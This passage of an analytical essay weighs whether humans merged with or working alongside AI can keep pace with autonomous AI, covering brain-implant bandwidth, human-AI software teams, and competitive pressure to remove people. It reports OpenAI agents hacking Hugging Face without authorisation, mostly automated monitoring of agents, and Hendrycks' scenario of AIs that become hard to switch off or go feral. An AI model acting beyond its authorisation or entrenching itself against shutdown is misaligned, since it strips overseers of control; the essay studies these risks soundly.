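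Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. The best cursor results so far, slightly above 10 bits per second, fit the prediction but barely test it, since an implant could also be slow because it records too few neurons or because its software decodes them badly. Neuralink announced a new performance record in October 2026, but The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* gives no bit rate for it. Implant users clearly outperforming the best mouse users on the same test would be stronger evidence against the limit.

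### Criticism of the estimate

The main published criticism of the estimate is that it leaves out most of what the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer (2024) of The New York Times that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He and J. Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply in Nature Neuroscience, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025).

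This is a good objection to the figure as a measure of the whole brain, but it barely supports Musk's claim, because a merged human doesn't need to send an AI the signals that keep her upright. Sauerbrei told Zimmer that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

The result also depends on what counts as information. Zheng and Meister's survey includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech in 17 languages. The speech figure counts distinctions between sounds. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) contrasts it with an estimate of about 13 bits per second at the level of words. Ten bits per second is therefore a rough figure, and 50 would be defensible for some tasks. Both are far below the terabits per second that Musk attributes to AI.

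A harder objection is that every measurement used a natural body. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, acknowledges that people might have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that nobody has measured, but thinks a very fast one is unlikely because the brain evolved to control a body. Mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume while their rhythms stayed at similar frequencies, perhaps because muscles still worked at the same speed. This makes the limit more plausible but doesn't prove it.

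Jiang also distinguishes between how much neural activity an implant records, how much software can decode, and how much the user recognises and confirms as what she meant to say. A speech implant might detect a word she is only considering or has decided not to say. More electrodes would reveal more such words, but she would still need time to choose among them. Conduit's automatic sending would save that time by letting a model choose for her.

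In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, chief executive of the implant company Paradromics, accepts a limit of 10 to 50 bits per second for decisions. He still wants implants that record much more, just as a speed camera needs a detailed image to read a number plate only a few characters long. He also argues that patients care about experience as well as output. Someone who wants to play golf again won't be satisfied with telling a robot to play for her. Angle has a commercial interest in high-bandwidth implants, but his argument for using them to restore lost abilities is persuasive. It gives no reason to expect people to make decisions faster, and he suggests himself that thinking may be the part that most needs replacing.

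A person can still contribute usefully at a low bit rate. Approving or stopping a plan takes one bit, and choosing the best of 1,000 research projects takes about ten. A keyboard is fast enough to deliver these choices, and a faster connection would deliver them sooner without improving them.

### What a perfect interface would save

Suppose a task has a 10-minute human step, with 4 minutes of reading and typing and 6 minutes of thinking, and a 1-minute AI step. An AI working alone could finish the whole task in 1 minute.

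Assuming that a perfect interface would remove all reading and typing time is generous to the merged human, since people spend much of their reading time understanding the text.

| | Reading and typing | Thinking | AI step | Total | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen and keyboard | 4 min | 6 min | 1 min | 11 min | 1 min |
| Perfect interface | 0 | 6 min | 1 min | 7 min | 1 min |
| Perfect interface, AI ten times faster | 0 | 6 min | 0.1 min | 6.1 min | 0.1 min |

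The interface cuts the total time by more than a third compared with an ordinary human-AI team, but the merged human still takes 7 times as long as the AI alone. When the AI becomes ten times faster, she finishes 0.9 minutes sooner but takes 61 times as long as the AI alone.

She would have to think 6 times faster to finish within twice the first AI's time, and 60 times faster to finish within twice the second's. More bandwidth would not make her any faster, because the interface has already saved all the time it can.

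A merged human could review only some of the AI's tasks. If she reviewed one in 100, the average time per task with a perfect interface would be 1.06 minutes instead of 1. This delay would be small, but the AI would do the other 99 tasks by itself, so most of the work would come from an autonomous AI.

Some work also has to wait for physical processes. If a task includes a laboratory experiment that takes a week, 6 minutes of human thought adds less than 0.1 percent to the total time, however fast the AI becomes. Speed alone would not be a reason to exclude her from that kind of work. The case for including her would then depend on whether she corrects more of the AI's mistakes than she introduces.

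### Bostrom's objection and the cyborg horse

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from devices outside the body, without the risks of brain surgery. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. He thought more data wouldn't help much because the bottleneck is how quickly the brain can extract meaning from it.

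Someone could also try to speed up the interpretation, but it involves almost the whole brain. Bostrom pointed out that an artificial system able to do all of that would itself be a general AI. Such a system would work just as well outside the skull. This version of merging comes close to replacing the brain, and the human part would no longer do the thinking.

He also doubted that brains could exchange thoughts the way computers exchange files. Computers can do this because they use standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing ideas. An implant would have to learn how its user represents a concept before it could write that concept into the user's brain.

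The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare a merged human to a cyborg horse. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine trying in 1908 to build a horse that could compete with Ford's Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers would build the racing car long before the horse, even if they started on the horse 20 years before the first mass-market car.

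The comparison between merged humans and autonomous AI is mainly about which technology arrives first. AI developers can change a model and test it immediately, while neuroscientists are still far from decoding how the brain stores beliefs and experience. The developers are like an engineer who can redesign every part of a car, while the neuroscientists are like someone improving a horse, who has to work around an animal she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares add that screens already put information into the brain efficiently, and that keyboards, mice and steering wheels are hard to beat for getting it out.

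An analogy can't show how long neurotechnology will take, and this one leaves out part of the merger proposal. A merged human would have the AI as well as her brain, so a closer comparison is a horse attached to a car. The horse has access to a fast engine, but the car might go faster without the horse. That depends on whether the horse contributes anything the engine can't, and advocates of merging assume without saying so that it does.

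Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that if an implant let someone control ten computers at once, an AI could control a million, and do so ten thousand times faster. They don't expect smarter people to compete with a superintelligence, but they support research on making people more intelligent because they think such people might help humanity avoid building a dangerous one.

### Whether implants could improve thinking itself

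The best reply to the bandwidth criticism is that an implant could improve memory, attention or judgement as well as move information. That could shorten the 6 minutes of thinking or make them more valuable.

There is some evidence that brain implants can improve memory. Hampson and colleagues (2018) studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories. They modelled the patterns of activity that accompanied successful recall, then stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns while the patients memorised images. Performance improved by about 35 percent. In an experiment by Ezzyat and colleagues (2018), a program stimulated the brains of 25 epilepsy patients when it detected a poor state for learning. The patients later recalled about 15 percent more words.

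Schiff and colleagues (2023) stimulated the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that helps regulate alertness, in five people with lasting effects from brain injuries. The participants completed a test of attention and mental flexibility in about 32 percent less time on average.

These experiments show that electrical stimulation can improve mental performance. But they were small, and all the participants had epilepsy or a brain injury, so some of the improvement may have come from restoring impaired functions, and a healthy person might gain less. Better recall would also help a merged human less than it would help someone working alone, because her AI can already store and search text.

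If a healthy person did get the full 32 percent reduction on all her thinking, the 6 minutes would fall to about 4. The merged human would then need 4.2 minutes, compared with 0.1 for the faster AI.

None of these experiments tested whether people made better decisions at work or got better at recognising an AI's mistakes. Improved judgement would help a merged human the most, but it has the least evidence behind it. Researchers would also need to know what to stimulate. They can look for brain activity that accompanies remembering a word, but it is much harder to identify the activity that accompanies correctly doubting a diagnosis.

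Implants could help people learn. Jiang thinks stimulation might guide changes in the brain and give people better feedback while they practise. Copying a finished skill would be much harder, because a pattern from one pianist's brain would have to suit another person's hands, muscle control, hearing and habits of correcting errors. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract concepts directly into the brain.

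### Whether AI could speed up neurotechnology

Advocates of merging can also argue that AI will help solve these problems. If neurotechnology advanced as quickly as AI does, its present limits would be a poor guide to the next decade. Merge Labs plans to use AI in its research on biology, neuroscience and devices, and OpenAI has agreed to work with the company on scientific models.

Neuralink has early results from one part of this plan. By October 2026 its participants had provided more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, over 9,000 of them from the first participant. The company used the recordings to train models that turn noisy signals into more stable ones. In one experiment, it transferred a model developed for its ninth participant to the second, leaving 99 percent of the model's internal settings unchanged. The transferred model still outperformed the second participant's existing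 decoder, according to The News International.

If this works for many people, new users could need much less training, and implants could improve without further surgery. But the results come from Neuralink's own blog and concern cursor control. They are evidence that AI can speed up getting commands out of the brain, which is what implants already do best, but not yet that it can make anyone think faster or judge better.

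AI also can't remove all the delays. Surgeons have to implant the devices, and researchers have to follow patients long enough to learn whether the electrodes keep working. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled back after the operation. Neuralink made changes, and the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, according to Tesla Mag, but the company had to operate on those people to find out. Neuralink took about eight years to reach its first patient and almost three more to get permission for a pivotal trial. Better models could shorten the design work, but healthy people would probably demand stronger evidence of safety than patients who have few alternatives.

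For merged humans to catch up, AI would have to speed up neurotechnology more than it speeds up its own development. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if scientists began to understand how the brain represents knowledge, AI researchers might be able to use partial findings before biologists knew enough to build a useful implant. Their conclusion that people can't keep pace applies to "unrestrained AI progress", and they want governments to halt AI research. A long halt would give neurotechnology more time than a race would, but people's position would then depend on the halt as much as on the implants.

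## 2025 to 2026: Human-AI teams in software and research

Many programmers now work closely with AI without an implant, by directing agents, AI programs that carry out a task over many steps. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the columnist Ross Douthat in Interesting Times' *Anthropic’s CEO* that software was already in its centaur phase, and that the phase might be very brief. In chess, centaurs, or teams of a human and an engine, kept an advantage over engines alone for about a decade. Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, so Amodei knows the subject well but also profits from high expectations of such tools.

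Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, described phases like this more generally in 2023. A field starts in a human period, when people clearly outperform AI. It enters a "cyborg period" when people and AI have comparable but different strengths, so human-AI teams do better than either alone. In the AI period that may follow, the human contribution is negligible or negative. Fields change at different times, and some might skip the cyborg period or never leave it. Kulveit thought that programming, visual art and trading were arguably in the cyborg period and that chess and Go had left it.

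A cyborg period is therefore a period of positive synergy, and testing Amodei's claim requires knowing how well the AI does alone. Kulveit also suggested imagining a project with $1,000 to divide between people and AI. The field has reached the AI period if moving the last dollar from AI to people would make the result worse. This could be true even while people still improve the AI's work, if spending the money on more computing would improve it further. Kulveit was unsure how to classify people who only tell the AI what they want, since they remain valuable even when the AI does everything else.

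### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of a human-AI team at work over several years comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main code.

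The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred model is roughly:

log(monthly pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + effect of adopting AI + effect of accumulated AI use

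By April 2026 the last two terms added up to 0.38. Since e^0.38 is about 1.46, AI had raised output by an estimated 46 percent. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from 14 to 42 percent, depending on the statistical method.

The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller effect could be due to chance. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7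 times.

These results all concern augmentation, because the study compared developers who used AI with developers who didn't and had no group of agents working without a developer. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored, but the label doesn't record whether a developer chose the task, corrected the agent several times or simply accepted its work.

### Human review as a limit on speed

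Writing code became faster, but people still had to review it. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The table uses the study's percentages to estimate what happened for every 100 pull requests the company had at the start.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
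| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number they didn't review at all rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer than others to go from first human review to merge.

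According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has also become the constraint inside Anthropic, which described this as an example of Amdahl's law. If review takes up a share r of the total time and AI makes everything else k times faster, then:

Overall speed-up = 1 / (r + (1 − r) / k)

If review takes a fifth of the time and everything else becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes 3.6 times faster. Making everything else 100 times faster raises this only to 4.8, and no speedup outside review can raise it above 5. To go further, a company has to spend less human time on review. The company that He and colleagues studied did this mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

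They found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the skipped human reviews would not have prevented many obvious errors. But these measures can miss security holes, outages and code that becomes difficult to maintain. The company also didn't choose at random which changes skipped human review, so people may still have checked the riskier ones.

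Public code shows a similar decline where agents do the most work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, examined repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. The human review rate stayed at about 80 percent for pull requests with no trace of AI. It was typically 8 points lower for those with traces, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. For people operating fleets of agents, the rate was below 30 percent, compared with about 50 percent in early 2024. These figures measure how much people check, but we would need to compare supervised and unsupervised agents on the same tasks to learn how much the checking helps.

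*On Autopilot?* (2026) compares open-source pull requests from people, from people using AI and from AI alone. Those from people using AI closed fastest on average, but most of them closed without any explicit review, and outside contributors using AI got approval with less scrutiny than core members did. The speed may therefore reflect less careful review rather than synergy. The contributors also didn't work on matching tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the team from the difficulty of the work.

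### What AI companies report about their own research

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) described this as a system that could set its own research questions with less human input.

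OpenAI also reported that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated 4 to 8 hours. It concluded that agents still require significant steering, especially on complex tasks.

This may well be true, but the intervention rate doesn't prove it. If people intervened in 55 of 100 successful tasks, and the agents would have completed 40 of those 55 anyway, the agents needed human help in only 15. People may also have ruined some tasks that the agents would have completed, and a count of successes leaves those out. The missing baseline is the agents' success rate on the same tasks without human intervention.

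For some jobs, OpenAI's researchers already seem to prefer an agent to a colleague. Several teams used to hold office hours to help others fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote. If this pattern reflects what agents are good at, the cyborg period may end at different times for different parts of the same job.

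Anthropic measures the division of work more directly, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February 2026. This is AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. At AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it would also have to identify the problem and put the solution into use.

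A rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months fits Amodei's prediction of a brief phase. But the index records who did the work, not how well they did it, so all three baselines are missing. A task could move up to AL4 because the agent improved or because a busy researcher stopped checking the intermediate steps. The remaining tasks may also be harder to automate than the first 26 percent, which would slow progress.

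Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. A company's assessment of its own work warrants caution. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Work records avoid some of these problems, but outsiders can't yet check the ratings. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

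Even the supervision is largely automated. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. One automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Researchers also provide some supervision, because they see the results of the agents they direct. But a company couldn't run 30,000 agents at once if people had to read everything they did.

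Anthropic also studied what people contribute when they use Claude Code. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. Sessions were more successful when the person knew more about the subject of the task, although experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. This suggests that people increasingly help by knowing what a program should do, and less often by knowing how to write it. However, people in other occupations may have attempted easier programs, and the comparison doesn't include Claude working alone.

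### Agents that did research alone

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the baseline that the company reports leave out. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling language models' personas, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was designed for. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

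The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but didn't help with the research. This surprised most of the project's collaborators. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

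Both authors nevertheless rejected the papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled their own. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests, and spent most of the remaining time supporting less interesting negative results. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

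A researcher who checked in after ten hours might have told the agent to keep its best idea and test it properly. That advice would take less than a minute to type and might have been worth more than days of the agent's work. We don't know whether it would have saved either paper, because the experiment didn't include a human-AI team. The original papers are also only a rough baseline for people working alone, since they took much longer to produce and used far more computing power.

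Still, this is the clearest sign that people have something to add. Earlier experiments found positive synergy on average where the person was better than the AI alone, and on these two questions the people were clearly better. The evidence is limited because there were only two papers, the reviewers knew an AI had written them, and some of the project's leaders were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed this and repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in many of the same ways.

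The result also doesn't apply to all technical work. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar agent built and released an iPhone app by itself. Agents have also beaten human experts at some research tasks with a numerical target, such as training a small language model more efficiently. An agent can try thousands of changes to improve a score, but no score measures whether a research idea is worth keeping. The joint phase will therefore probably end sooner for work that a program can grade.

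### Failure, rules and trust

A person's presence on a human-AI team is evidence of synergy only if the AI would do worse without her. She may be there instead because a rule requires it or because somebody wouldn't trust the result otherwise.

At the company He and colleagues studied, humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment. Such an approval may satisfy a company policy or make a particular person responsible for the change, and the prospect of a review may make the author more careful. But the approval usually leaves the code unchanged, so counting every approval as a case where the AI needed a human would greatly overestimate what people add.

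Trust in an AI can also depend on what it does beyond its task. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The agents were skilled enough to do their work, but they also took actions nobody had authorised. Counting only completed tasks would make the pause look like lost output, even if it prevented serious harm.

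Better models should reduce the number of errors that people need to correct, but the rules requiring human approval won't necessarily change, so people may keep approving work long after they have stopped improving it. A company under pressure to move faster may instead stop reviewing before it knows whether its reviewers were catching important mistakes.

### A test of whether the joint phase is ending

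The most informative experiment would randomly assign tasks either to an agent working alone or to the same agent with a person who may intervene. Graders wouldn't know whether a person had been involved, and they would check the work again months later for defects. Random assignment is essential because people tend to intervene when something is going wrong, so comparing tasks with and without interventions could make even useful interventions look harmful.

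To apply Kulveit's money test, a second group of agents working alone could receive extra computing power worth as much as the person's time.

If teams complete 80 percent of tasks and agents alone complete 75 percent, a trial would need about 560 tasks in each group for the difference to be twice what chance would typically produce. The company in He and colleagues' study averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so a large software firm could run such a trial quickly. Open-ended research would take much longer to test, because experts need days to grade each project.

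The joint phase would be ending in a field if the human-AI team's advantage over AI alone shrank towards zero over several generations of models, including on the hardest tasks. One trial that found no difference wouldn't be enough, since the people might have lacked practice or a good way of working with the agent, or the trial might not have been large enough to rule out a small but valuable advantage. Falling review rates and a growing share of AI-led work are much weaker signs, because both can happen while people are still improving the results.

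## Whether competition would remove the human

A company may have good reason to drop a person who still improves its AI's work. It has to pay her, and the work may have to wait while she thinks. If it cares only about profit, it will drop her when:

Value she adds < her cost + cost of the delay

Positive synergy between a human and an AI is not enough to keep the human in the job. Suppose an AI drafts contracts and a person checks each one. She finds a serious mistake in 2 of every 100, and each catch saves the firm $1,000, so she adds $20 per contract. Her time costs $10 and the delay costs $5, so the firm is $5 better off per contract for keeping her. Then a new model makes half as many mistakes. She now adds $10 and still costs $15, so the firm does better without her, even though she and the AI together still produce better contracts than the AI alone.

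How much the delay from human review matters depends on the work. An AI can start the next contract while a person reads the last one, so the delay matters only if someone is waiting for the result. In high-frequency trading, an opportunity may vanish in a fraction of a second, before a person could approve the trade.

The firm also has to guess how much she adds, since few have run the kind of trial that would measure it.

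### From tools to agents

In 2016, some researchers hoped to make advanced AI safe by using it only as a tool. It would give advice, as Google Maps does, and people would decide whether to act on it. Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents, which act for themselves.

His economic argument is that a person slows the software down. By Amdahl's law, if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, speeding up the software can never make those decisions more than twice as fast. The faster the software gets, the more a firm gains by removing her. At some point the firm may accept an AI that is worse than she is in other respects.

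Branwen also argued that acting makes an AI more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a question, so it learns more from the same amount of computation. If this is right, a merged human who insisted on approving every step would slow the AI's learning as well as its work.

He gave several examples of people losing their role in operating or supervising machines. The US Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to supervise its drones, and he saw signs that the workload was leading them to approve decisions without real scrutiny. According to an update to the essay, Pentagon papers had begun by 2019 to discuss autonomous weapons whose actions people would only audit afterwards. In aviation, he thought it was unclear whether human pilots still made flights safer overall, because human error now caused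 most accidents.

Yet passenger jets still fly with two pilots. Branwen allowed for such exceptions. He thought regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". The argument assumes that a person has to approve each action, that the AI is good enough to act alone, and that at least one competitor is willing to let it.

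The main objection to the idea that competition must remove all human control is that there are many possibilities between an AI that only gives advice and one that acts without restriction. Trading programs place orders without asking anyone, but the firms that run them tightly restrict what they can do. Setting these limits in advance doesn't slow down individual trades. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't help a merged human much, because she would be deciding alongside the AI, and these firms have already eliminated that role.

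AI has moved towards agents largely as the essay predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, explains that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

### Natural selection among AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described how a company might gradually lose its human overseers. In his scenario, people check the AI's output carefully at first. After months or years without finding anything to correct, the company stops the checks to save money. It then gives the AI vaguer goals and eventually access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose out to those that do.

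He also made a more general argument. Natural selection doesn't require DNA. It operates on any population that meets three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- Variation: members of the population differ.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection, because developers build many different ones, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks concluded that selection would favour selfish AIs, meaning those that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, an AI built so deeply into a company's operations that nobody dares to switch it off is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off.

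This broad definition of selfishness often includes an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. Competition could therefore remove people without any AI wanting power, simply because companies kept choosing whatever worked best.

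An advocate of merging might answer that groups make better decisions when their members think differently, so a team of AIs would benefit from including a person. Hendrycks accepted that this may be true at first, but he compared a team of people and much more capable AIs to a jury of adults and toddlers, whose variety would not make it wiser.

A small calculation shows when he would be right. Suppose three AIs vote on yes/no questions, each is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right 97.2 percent of the time. If a person who is right 70 percent of the time replaces one of the AIs, the figure falls to 93.6 percent, which is still better than one AI alone. If the person just guesses, it falls to 90 percent, the same as one AI alone. In practice, AIs often make the same mistakes, as the image-recognition experiments found, which makes the third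 AI less useful and the person more likely to be the better choice.

### Domesticated AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but think the conditions are too easy to meet to support such a strong conclusion. In the wild, new traits arise by accident and nobody chooses which animals survive. AI developers choose which systems to release, understand something about how they work and can redesign them from scratch. This makes AI development more like dog breeding, in which breeders have often selected for obedience.

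Competition between companies doesn't necessarily change this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

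Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than either of these. A nuclear reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, while a general-purpose AI has countless uses, and its developers don't fully understand how it works. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. In Quillette (2026), Boudry called natural selection "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures" and found it strange that people who worry about AI give it so little attention.

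The comparison with domestication is a strong reply to the claim that competition will produce selfish AIs, but a much weaker reply to the claim that it will remove people from the work. A farmer who breeds a more obedient sheepdog needs fewer shepherds. Similarly, a company that makes its AI reliable and obedient has less reason to pay someone to watch it. A company with foresight could keep people if it expected to regret losing them, but it could also plan their removal.

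### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument from companies to whole societies in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They think economies, states and cultures have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. Governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies needed workers and customers. Once machines can fill these roles better, institutions can grow without improving people's lives. Decision-makers then come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist lose out to those who don't.

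Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure in one part of society to spread to the others. For example, voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people would have the money and motive to influence the state and public opinion. Their argument depends on this influence outweighing people's resistance.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that people would still own the machines. They would stop earning wages, but the income from AI would go to the human owners of capital. AIs could invest this money for them, and governments could tax any wages that AIs earned. If the AIs do what people want, he thinks the likely result is extreme inequality, with a few people holding most of the wealth and power. He finds it hard to see how that small group would then lose control, since they would have AI advisers to warn them and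 would need to reach agreement with only a few rivals.

One difficulty with this reply is that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on dividends could lose her only income if the state stops protecting her shares. She would also have less bargaining power with the state, which wouldn't need her labour.

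Davidson doesn't dispute that people would do almost none of the work, and he expects them to make almost none of the decisions either. He thinks this could be good if the AIs are more competent and share human goals. He disagrees with Kulveit mainly about who stays in control afterwards, which is a separate question from whether the human part of a team survives.

A more basic objection comes from the sociological literature. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that the feedback in Kulveit's account always makes the problem worse. Nothing pushes back. In reality, people respond to what they expect a technology to do to them, and they may organise against it before it arrives. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people can still decide not to walk through. I

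 think

 this is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats removal as inevitable. But opposition only keeps people in their jobs if it changes what firms gain by dropping them, or what the law allows.

### How a small advantage compounds

These arguments all rely on competitors who drop people growing faster than those who keep them. Even a small difference in growth matters if it lasts. Let s be the autonomous firms' share of a market and g their growth advantage per period. Each period, the ratio of their output to everyone else's rises by a factor of 1 + g, so after t periods:

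s / (1 − s) = [starting share / (1 − starting share)] × (1 + g)^t

If they start with 1 percent of the market, the ratio starts at 1/99, and they reach half the market when (1 + g)^t = 99.

| Growth advantage per period | Periods to reach half the market | Periods to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 924 |
| 10% | 48 | 96 |
| 50% | 11 | 23 |

This illustration uses invented growth rates, but it shows why early market shares can be misleading. With a 10 percent advantage, autonomous firms would still have less than 7 percent of the market after 20 periods.

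The result depends on whether the advantage lasts. Suppose it starts at 10 percent but shrinks by a tenth each period, because rivals find better ways to use people or the easiest savings run out. Autonomous firms would then level off at about 2.6 percent of the market. If the advantage started at 50 percent and shrank at the same rate, they would level off at about 47 percent.

Other things could change the pattern too. Some customers might insist on people, which would limit the autonomous firms' share. A shortage of chips or electricity might stop those firms from growing, or one disaster might bankrupt several of them at once. The calculation could also understate how quickly firms would drop their people, since a firm that sees its autonomous rivals growing can do so before it loses customers.

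### Comparative advantage

Economists usually argue that people could still find work once AI is better at everything, because employment depends on comparative advantage, meaning who gives up less by doing a task. An AI that spends an hour on one job can't spend that hour on another.

Suppose a business needs two kinds of work, analyses and routine checks, and the AI is better at both.

| | Analyses per hour | Checks per hour |
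|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 |
| Person | 1 | 10 |

The person is worse than the AI at both tasks, but she gives up only a tenth of an analysis for every check she does, while the AI gives up a whole one. The business has 10 hours of AI time and 10 hours of the person's time, and it needs 100 checks. If the AI does the checks, it spends one hour on them and produces 900 analyses in the other nine. The person adds 10, for a total of 910. If the person spends her 10 hours doing all the checks, the AI can produce 1,000 analyses. That is 90 more than if she worked on analyses, and 100 more than the AI could produce without her.

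In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin use the common comparison of people to ants. Even a superintelligence might gain from trading with the ants, because its time has other uses.

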